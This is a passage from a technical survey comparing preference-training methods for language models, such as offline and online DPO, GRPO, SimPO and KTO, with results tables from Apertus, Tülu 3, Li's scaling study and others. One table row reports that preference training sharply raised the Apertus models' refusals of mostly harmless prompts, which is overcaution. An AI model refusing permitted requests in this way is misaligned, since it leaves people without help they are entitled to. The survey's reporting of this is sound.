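| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
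| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On Math500, the scores for semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO are too close to rank the methods, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points. Answers up to 99 steps old worked as well as new ones. Offline DPO gained about half as much over the starting model as online DPO did.

Refreshing helped more on the chat benchmarks. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 12 on Arena-Hard. GRPO scored about 4 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about 4 points higher on Arena-Hard. But the Arena-Hard results depend on the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, online DPO led GRPO by 60.1 to 55.0. Semi-online DPO with s = 10 scored within a point of online DPO under the older judge, but 7 points behind it under GPT-4o.

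All the answers in the offline runs came from the starting model, so unfamiliar text from other models cannot explain the gap. The chat comparison is cleaner than the mathematics one because every DPO run in it kept the reference model fixed. In mathematics, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference model as well as the generating model, which loosened the KL penalty and may account for part of their 5-point lead.

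However, the benefit may be smaller for a developer with plenty of prompts than it was in the chat experiment, which used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes. The online policy generated new answers on each pass, while the offline policy kept learning from the starting model's answers. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on separate prompts, which limits the damage from overtraining, but more prompts might have helped the offline version. They also tested only one starting model.

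Training on newly generated answers improves a policy mainly on what the reward measures. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 32.0 to 36.2. A run that mixed both kinds of prompt, each with its own reward, scored 57.3 on Math500, 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

### Length and variety when the policy writes its own data

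Online training can amplify a flaw in the reward. The chat reward model favoured long answers, so the longer answers in each group tended to be chosen. The policy then wrote longer answers, and the reward model again favoured the longest of these, so answer length grew during the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues left the training unchanged and selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

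In mathematics, by contrast, some online DPO runs ended up with extremely short answers, and the reward on the validation problems fell. At the start, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so the chosen answers tended to be short. When the reference model stayed fixed, the model could learn to give short answers even when this made them less accurate. Faster training also increased this risk. In the stable runs, which refreshed the reference model, answers gradually grew longer.

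The answers also became less varied. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs with both DPO and GRPO. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer each time. If all its answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the problem yields no preference pair. Adding a reward for higher entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. Offline DPO may have the same problem, but the measurements could not show it because they covered only the generating model's answers. Entropy fell less in the chat runs.

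Lanchantin and colleagues found that several changes to the loss made little difference in mathematics. Adding an SFT term did not help, and the chosen answers' log-probabilities did not fall much without it, so likelihood displacement seems to have been a smaller problem here than in the offline experiments of Razin and colleagues. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one was not much better than using a single random pair, and neither was combining the DPO and GRPO losses.

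### Apertus 1.5

Xu, Turki and colleagues compared offline and online DPO while developing the 8B and 70B Apertus 1.5 models. Both versions used almost the same prompts. For the offline version, 24 other models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. For the online version, the 8B policy generated 12 answers to each prompt, and the smaller of the team's two judge models selected the best and worst.

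The origin of the answers was not the only difference. The offline version used length-normalised DPO with β = 25, while the online version used the ordinary loss with β = 0.1 and a higher learning rate. The experiment therefore compares two complete recipes. These were the results from an intermediate 8B checkpoint:

| Training | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
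| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Both kinds of pair in every step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO leads offline DPO by an average of 0.6 points over the 33 development tests, but more than two-thirds of that lead comes from one reading-comprehension test, SQuADv2, where online DPO scored 27.2 and offline DPO 13.6. Offline DPO led on AlpacaEval by 49.9 to 38.6. Online DPO was ahead on four of the six held-out tests, which the team did not use to choose checkpoints.

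Combining the two methods worked best on this checkpoint. But when the team repeated the comparison on four final SFT checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the combination, so the released 8B model uses only online pairs.

In an earlier test of learning rates, a coding error meant that the answers in the "online" runs came from the initial model rather than the current policy. These runs were therefore offline training on the model's own answers and cannot show whether refreshing them helps. The best run still averaged 56.1, compared with 55.4 for training on the 24 other models' answers and 51.7 for the starting checkpoint. A model's own answers can evidently be as useful as those from a pool that includes much larger models, although the judge and the loss differed here too.

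At 70B, the team compared the methods on a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

| Measure | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Instruction-following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Following the Apertus charter | 50.9 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
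| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO's lead comes largely from chat, tool use and the charter (a published statement of principles for the models), and it did worse on knowledge and instruction-following. Length probably explains part of the difference in chat. The earlier reinforcement learning had shortened the model's answers from 367 tokens to 253. Offline DPO roughly doubled the shorter length, because the policy learned from other models' longer answers. A policy that learns only from its own short answers has few long ones to choose from.

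The online run may also have had poor settings, because it used the learning rate and β that the team had selected for the 8B model. On the older Apertus 1.0 70B, the same settings cut answers from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β avoided this damage. The half-point result is therefore weak evidence that offline DPO is better for large models.

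The team trained the released 70B model with offline DPO to restore longer answers, then with online DPO at a lower learning rate. The table below shows what the preference stage added to each model. The final evaluation used different judges and tests, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

| Measure | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests, average | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
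| Held-out tests, average | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Tool use | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Degenerate outputs | 1.7% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| Refusals of harmless-looking-harmful prompts | 7.6% | 79.0% | 24.7% | 67.6% |

The last row covers prompts that are mostly harmless but resemble harmful ones. Some deserve a refusal, but the increase shows that both models became far more cautious.

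Nearly a quarter of the 8B model's average gain comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Reinforcement learning had lowered its score on that test from 50.8 to 27.6. The score then rose to 75.5, so about half of the rise was a recovery. The gains on held-out tests were smaller, especially at 70B. One reason may be that the held-out set has no tests of chat or tool use, where preference training helped most. Another may be that the team made its choices using the development tests.

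### A better chosen answer or a wider gap?

The Apertus team built its offline pairs from the best and worst of 24 answers, which gives both a good chosen answer and a wide gap between it and the rejected one. Two studies from 2025 tried to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from the effect of the gap. Both used DPO on Tülu 3 8B SFT, the Allen Institute's supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but they reached different conclusions.

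In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two answers, even if it could already write better ones. They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs reduced the average to 1.1.

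They then replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. In the original data, GPT-4o chose among answers from many models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues used answers from two small models and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
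| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on answers from the best pair of small models matched training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated the pair's chosen answers at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. Even answers from the 1.5B model improved the policy, which scores 11 points higher than that model. Model size was also a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Labelling the original data with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000.

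Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers by training on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The trained models' scores rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped mainly when they were clearly worse than the policy's own.

Two of the 21 pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, probably because the rejected answers were also much better than the policy's own, so training lowered the probability of good text. This may also explain why Tang and colleagues had so little success with pairs from their finished online policy, since the same strong model had written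 both answers in each pair.

Geng and colleagues also prove a simplified version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. There, a classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. Write α₀ for the student, and α⁺ and α⁻ for the better and worse teachers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points partly in the correct direction whenever α⁺ is greater than α⁻, however poor both are. The student can improve if

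(α⁺ − α⁻)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · e

where e measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. For a student with α₀ = 0.8 and teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.072, so e must be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors seldom overlap by more than a little. Real language models learn from similar data and probably share more of their errors, so the proof supports the idea without guaranteeing that it works in practice.

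Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude instead that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from worst to second-best lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6.

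In that test, improving the chosen answer also widened the gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to vary the two separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised them by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. Scores on other benchmarks changed less, but mostly in the same direction.

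The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Widening the gaps would have done little for Pan and colleagues if even their narrow gaps were past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off. Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen answers may also have been worse than the policy's own answers, and Geng and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers matters in that case. The studies used different scoring models, so their scores cannot be compared to confirm either explanation.

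Pan and colleagues go further and argue that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. But their own formula for the best DPO policy does not imply this:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π⁺(y | x)/π⁻(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. Suppose that 40% of the chosen answers, 30% of the rejected ones and 60% of the policy's answers before training show their working. The best policy then shows its working 70% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.1. Both policies go well beyond the 40% in the chosen answers, much as the model with the bold headings did. Geng and colleagues' best policy also outscored the model that wrote its chosen answers, by 36.1 to 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

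The chosen answers do set a limit in a form of online training studied by Pan and colleagues, where a fixed outside source supplies the chosen answers and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The average gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own answers is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the probability of the rejected answers therefore has almost no net effect, and the update is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In their experiment, this method scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same chosen answers. The result does not apply to ordinary online DPO, where the policy writes both answers and the chosen ones can improve as the policy does.

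Adding a small share of the model's own answers can still improve a stored dataset. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by adding rejected answers from the model, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with the highest-quality chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

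## Do newer variants improve on DPO, and do rankings hold as models grow?

A few variants beat DPO on chat benchmarks, though usually by less than the gain from better preference labels. SimPO has the best-supported lead. In two research groups' experiments with 7B and 8B models, its length-adjusted win rate was 3 to 6 points higher than DPO's. It is less clear whether rankings hold as models grow. In a study of models from 0.5B to 7B, SimPO moved from last place to first, but the first-place result comes from a single training run and depends on how answers were scored.

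### SimPO's gains over DPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods from four starting points. Two were the pretrained models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The other two were the developers' Instruct versions of these models. Each Instruct model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst.

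Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, repeated these comparisons with a similar recipe while testing a method of their own. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | DPO (Meng) | SimPO (Meng) | DPO (Yuan) | SimPO (Yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
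| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |

SimPO leads in all eight comparisons, and also in all eight on Arena-Hard, where its lead ranges from 0.6 to 7.5 points. But the two groups' DPO scores for Mistral 7B after SFT differ by 7.5 points, which is more than SimPO's lead in either group. A variant's score therefore means little unless the same group also ran DPO.

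In the SimPO paper, six of the seven other methods had lower length-adjusted win rates than DPO from all four starting points. The seventh, R-DPO, which penalises length, beat DPO from three of the four, by at most 2.3 points.

Changing the labels had a larger effect than changing the loss. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's length-adjusted score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. They conclude that differences between algorithms shrink as the data improve, but their figures support this only in part. SimPO's length-adjusted lead grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points with the new pairs, although the two methods tied at 47.5 without the adjustment.

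Yuan and colleagues' own method, HyPO, changes how DPO uses the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed this gap to 1. The policy still favours the rejected answer, but because the gap has shrunk by 2, DPO with β = 1 reduces the pair's weight to 0.12. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on pairs where it favours the rejected answer, so the weight is 0.73.

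HyPO averaged 8.9 points more than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 across the two Llama models. The lead fell to 4.7 points without two additions, an extra target margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO. This is still a substantial gain, but HyPO's developers reported it themselves, as SimPO's developers did with its first results.

### Better chat scores and worse mathematics

Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K's school word problems. Several of the methods add an SFT term to the loss. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the original labels, the results divide along that line:

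| Method | SFT term | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| CPO | Yes | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| RRHF | Yes | 31.3 | 66.1 |
| ORPO | Yes | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| IPO | No | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| KTO | No | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | No | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| DPO | No | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | No | 41.1 | 43.9 |

The methods with an SFT term kept most of the model's mathematical ability but barely improved its chat score. Similarly, adding an SFT term to the version of SimPO with better labels raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

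One explanation is likelihood displacement, which an SFT term counteracts. Another is that the term keeps the model closer to where it started. The pattern is weaker for other models. Starting from Mistral 7B after SFT, RRHF, which has an SFT term, cut the GSM8K score from 28.1 to 4.8, while KTO, which has none, raised it to 38.5.

### Comparisons by other groups

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks, using UltraFeedback and three versions of Mistral 7B. They conclude that KTO consistently did best. KTO led on nearly every benchmark when training began from an SFT model, and its strong result in mathematics matches Meng and colleagues' figure for a similar model.

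When training started from Mistral 7B Instruct, however, the best method depended on the test. IPO led on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 10, with 7.60 against 7.51 for both DPO and KTO. CPO led on GSM8K and DPO on TruthfulQA. KTO had the highest average on seven reasoning tests, but it beat DPO by only 0.3 points. The study used one model size. Li notes that it did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so such small differences could be due to chance.

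The starting point had a clearer effect. When Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the pretrained model directly, DPO and IPO scored worse on MT-Bench than SFT alone, while KTO and CPO scored about as well as SFT.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tuned each algorithm extensively, and Li counts about 3,500 runs at a single model size. The consistent top performers were IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Plain DPO therefore stayed in the leading group when its rivals were carefully tuned too.

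Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods using the same SFT stage and the same hyperparameter search, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. Four are pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and also push each answer's score up or down separately.

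Suppose the chosen answer scores 4 and the rejected one scores 1. With β = 1, DPO's loss is only 0.05, because the ranking is already clear. The pointwise method ASFT has a loss of 1.33, nearly all of it from the rejected answer, whose score is still above zero. ASFT therefore keeps lowering that score even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

| Method | Type | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
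|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On the summaries, seven of the eight methods lie within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and no split separates the 8B scores more than pairwise versus pointwise, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70. Differences within the pairwise group are small. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

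When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 3B model on UltraFeedback, the two groups of methods were hard to tell apart. They suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on easy pairs. This would matter only for tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither group of methods can do much on hard ones. The explanation fits their results, but they judged each task's difficulty after seeing the scores, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

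Their study also shows how much a method's rank can depend on its training recipe, so a method that scores poorly may just have unsuitable settings. ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in its usual one-stage form and 24.1 with SFT moved to a separate stage, slightly above DPO's 23.4. It scored only 13.4 when the SFT term was kept in the loss after the separate stage, which may explain ORPO's low chat scores in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points.

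### Li's comparison from 0.5B to 7B

Li tested methods at several model sizes using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, in about 240 training runs that cost roughly $705 in computing time. All the methods shared the same code. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, so they reflect whether answers to mathematics problems were correct rather than people's taste. SFT used the dataset's written solutions.

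These are the accuracies on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. SGRPO is a version of GRPO that limits the step size for each token separately.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
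| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5B, reinforcement learning with SGRPO did best and SimPO did worst, 19 points behind, but at 7B SimPO did best and SFT did worst. Li did not run SGRPO above 1.5B because it needed two processors per run, so the study did not test whether reinforcement learning keeps its lead in larger models. SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5B. At 0.5B, it took 46 times as long as the best direct methods and scored slightly lower.

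The version of GRPO also mattered. At 1.5B parameters, the GSPO version scored 39.6% after one pass through the data, while the CISPO version scored 5.2%. CISPO's low score was probably due to a training fault, since its KL measurements became invalid numbers.

### Does "no significant winner" mean no difference?

Li also trained 20 direct losses, including DPO, at 1.5B parameters with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9% and DPOP at 53.6%, but none of these gains was statistically significant. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

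The experiment was too small to show this. With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false result by chance, so Li divided it by 19, to 0.26%. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across its five runs, and the median variant's was 2.13. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is therefore

√((2.27² + 2.13²)/5) ≈ 1.4 points

With so few runs and such a strict threshold, a difference must be at least about 4.3 times its standard error to count as a win. A typical variant therefore had to score 6 points above DPO, and it needed a true advantage of about 7.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, but for a typical variant the chance was less than 1%. Raising that to 80% would take about 145 runs per method.

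Gains of 2 to 5 points, which would matter to most developers, remain possible. Without the correction for 19 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The true gain is probably towards the lower end, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But ORPO has an SFT term and DPOP has a term that protects the chosen answer's probability, so both results fit Meng and colleagues' finding that such terms help preserve mathematical ability.

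Li didn't tune the variants separately, and SimPO's settings were far from the recommended ones. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of at least 2. SimPO's target is a gap of γ/β between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. With Li's settings, the target was 5, which would make the chosen answer's tokens about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's on average. Meng and colleagues' targets ranged from 0.12 to 0.8.

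With such a distant target, SimPO weights pairs almost equally. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1 gets a weight of 0.65, and one that it ranks correctly by 1 gets 0.60. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the weights are 0.98 and 0.25. SimPO's poor result at 1.5B is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with suitable settings.

### The seed bug

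Repeated runs normally use different random seeds, which put the training data in a different order each time. Li found that the code had not passed the seed to the part of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were often identical. All three of the original DPO runs at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18%.

Li fixed the bug and repeated the main runs at 1.5B with three seeds. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking stayed the same. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so each 7B score still comes from a single run.

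The bug may also have affected the 20-loss comparison. For twelve of the methods, the final training loss was exactly the same under all five seeds, which suggests that their runs were identical too. Identical models should give identical answers in Li's tests, which involve no random sampling, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds. Until this variation is explained, the reported standard deviations are uncertain. Even if every method varied as little as DPO did in the three repeated runs, a variant would need a lead of about 2 points to be significant.

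### Does the ranking really reverse at 7B?

Li's main scores use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Flexible matching also accepts answers in other formats. At 3B, the starting model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, so the 3B column in the table mostly measures whether a model follows the format. At 7B, the scoring rule changes the winner:

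| Method | Strict | Flexible | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

SimPO scored higher under the strict rule than under the flexible one, so the flexible rule must have missed some correct answers that the strict rule found. Perhaps the model kept writing after giving its answer and the flexible rule picked up a later number. Li takes the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but a perfectly formatted answer should score the same under both rules.

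If each 7B model is scored by the rule that gives it the higher score, SimPO leads DPO by less than a point, or about 11 problems. Under strict scoring it leads by only 26 problems, and each method was run only once. This evidence is too weak to say that SimPO overtakes DPO at 7B, but SimPO did catch up after trailing by about 10 points at 1.5B.

SFT's fall in the rankings is more convincing. Under both scoring rules, it beat DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at 1.5B and came last at 7B. This is probably because a small model can learn a lot from GSM8K's written solutions, while a 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less to gain from imitating them. Sharma and colleagues similarly predicted from their simulation that feedback does better than imitation once a model can match its teacher.

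The training technique changed with model size, which complicates the comparison. The main experiment updated every parameter in models up to 3B, but at 7B it used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found similar scores. SFT, for example, scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it. But formatting failures dominated the scores at 3B, so the test might have missed an effect on problem-solving.

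Li also argues that the choice of method stops mattering outside the training task, because the 19-point spread between methods on GSM8K at 1.5B shrank to 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The ranking also changed, with SimPO moving up to second. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so both the spread and the new ranking could be due to chance.

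On three general benchmarks, every trained 1.5B model averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model. Training on GSM8K apparently had almost no effect on these scores, so they can hardly show which method works better on general tasks. A fair comparison would need broader training data, like that used in the chat experiments, which found clear differences between methods.

### Larger models

Yuan and colleagues repeated their comparison on Mistral Nemo Instruct, which has 12 billion parameters. SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the length adjustment (52.1 to 50.4), but lower without it (46.4 to 49.2) and on Arena-Hard (33.9 to 35.5). HyPO beat both on all three measures by at least 3.4 points. SimPO's advantage over DPO may shrink as models grow, or it may shrink when the starting model is stronger, since its lead on Arena-Hard was already only 0.6 points for Llama 3 8B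 Instruct.

Gorbatovski and colleagues extended their comparison to mathematics with Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B. Pairwise methods again matched or beat pointwise ones at both sizes. The Apertus experiments go up to 70B, but they compare sources of training answers, so they cannot show which loss is better at that size.

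## Which methods trained the main open-weight models, and what did each stage add?

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on human comparisons in 2023. Two years later, the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 without human comparisons, using preference pairs from other models and rewards from programs and a judge model. In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning rather than replacing it, and how much each stage seems to add depends on what came before it.

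### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 Chat in batches, used them to improve its reward models, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the early versions with rejection sampling and no PPO. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those answers as in SFT. Meta added PPO only at the end, starting from a model already trained with rejection sampling.

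Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected answers, so they learned from a much stronger model as well as from human preferences. Comparisons with Llama 2 Chat at 7B or 13B, including the one in UltraFeedback, therefore don't show what human feedback alone can do at that size.

Hugging Face trained Zephyr 7B more cheaply, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on UltraChat conversations and then running DPO on UltraFeedback's AI-labelled pairs. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that the model scored higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters. But the two models were pretrained differently, and GPT-4 judged the responses in both UltraFeedback and MT-Bench. Zephyr's developers warned that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output, and that it also favours long answers that may be wrong.

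They also left open whether the recipe would work for much larger models. The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 soon used DPO on UltraFeedback to train models with up to 70B parameters. A year later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) credited both models with strong chat results but found them behind in mathematics and on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

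For Llama 3, Meta kept human preferences but switched from PPO to DPO. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta still used a reward model to select the best one for the next round of SFT. Meta has not released the preference data, so outsiders cannot repeat its comparison of the two algorithms.

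### Tülu 3 and its choice of algorithm

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models at 8B, 70B and 405B. After SFT on about 939,000 prompts, the Allen Institute built preference pairs much as in UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge. Including some answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model improved the results. The 8B model was trained on about 271,000 pairs.

The choice of judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4o, at 57.2.

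To choose an algorithm, they trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with each candidate:

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no further training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO, the method Tülu 3 uses, improved on the starting checkpoint, but it also had the most runs. Its best run made one pass through the data, and the same settings with three passes scored 53.4. The only run of plain DPO made three passes, so some of its 2-point deficit may come from training for too long. The experiment was a reasonable way to find a working recipe, but weak evidence that length normalisation itself caused the improvement.

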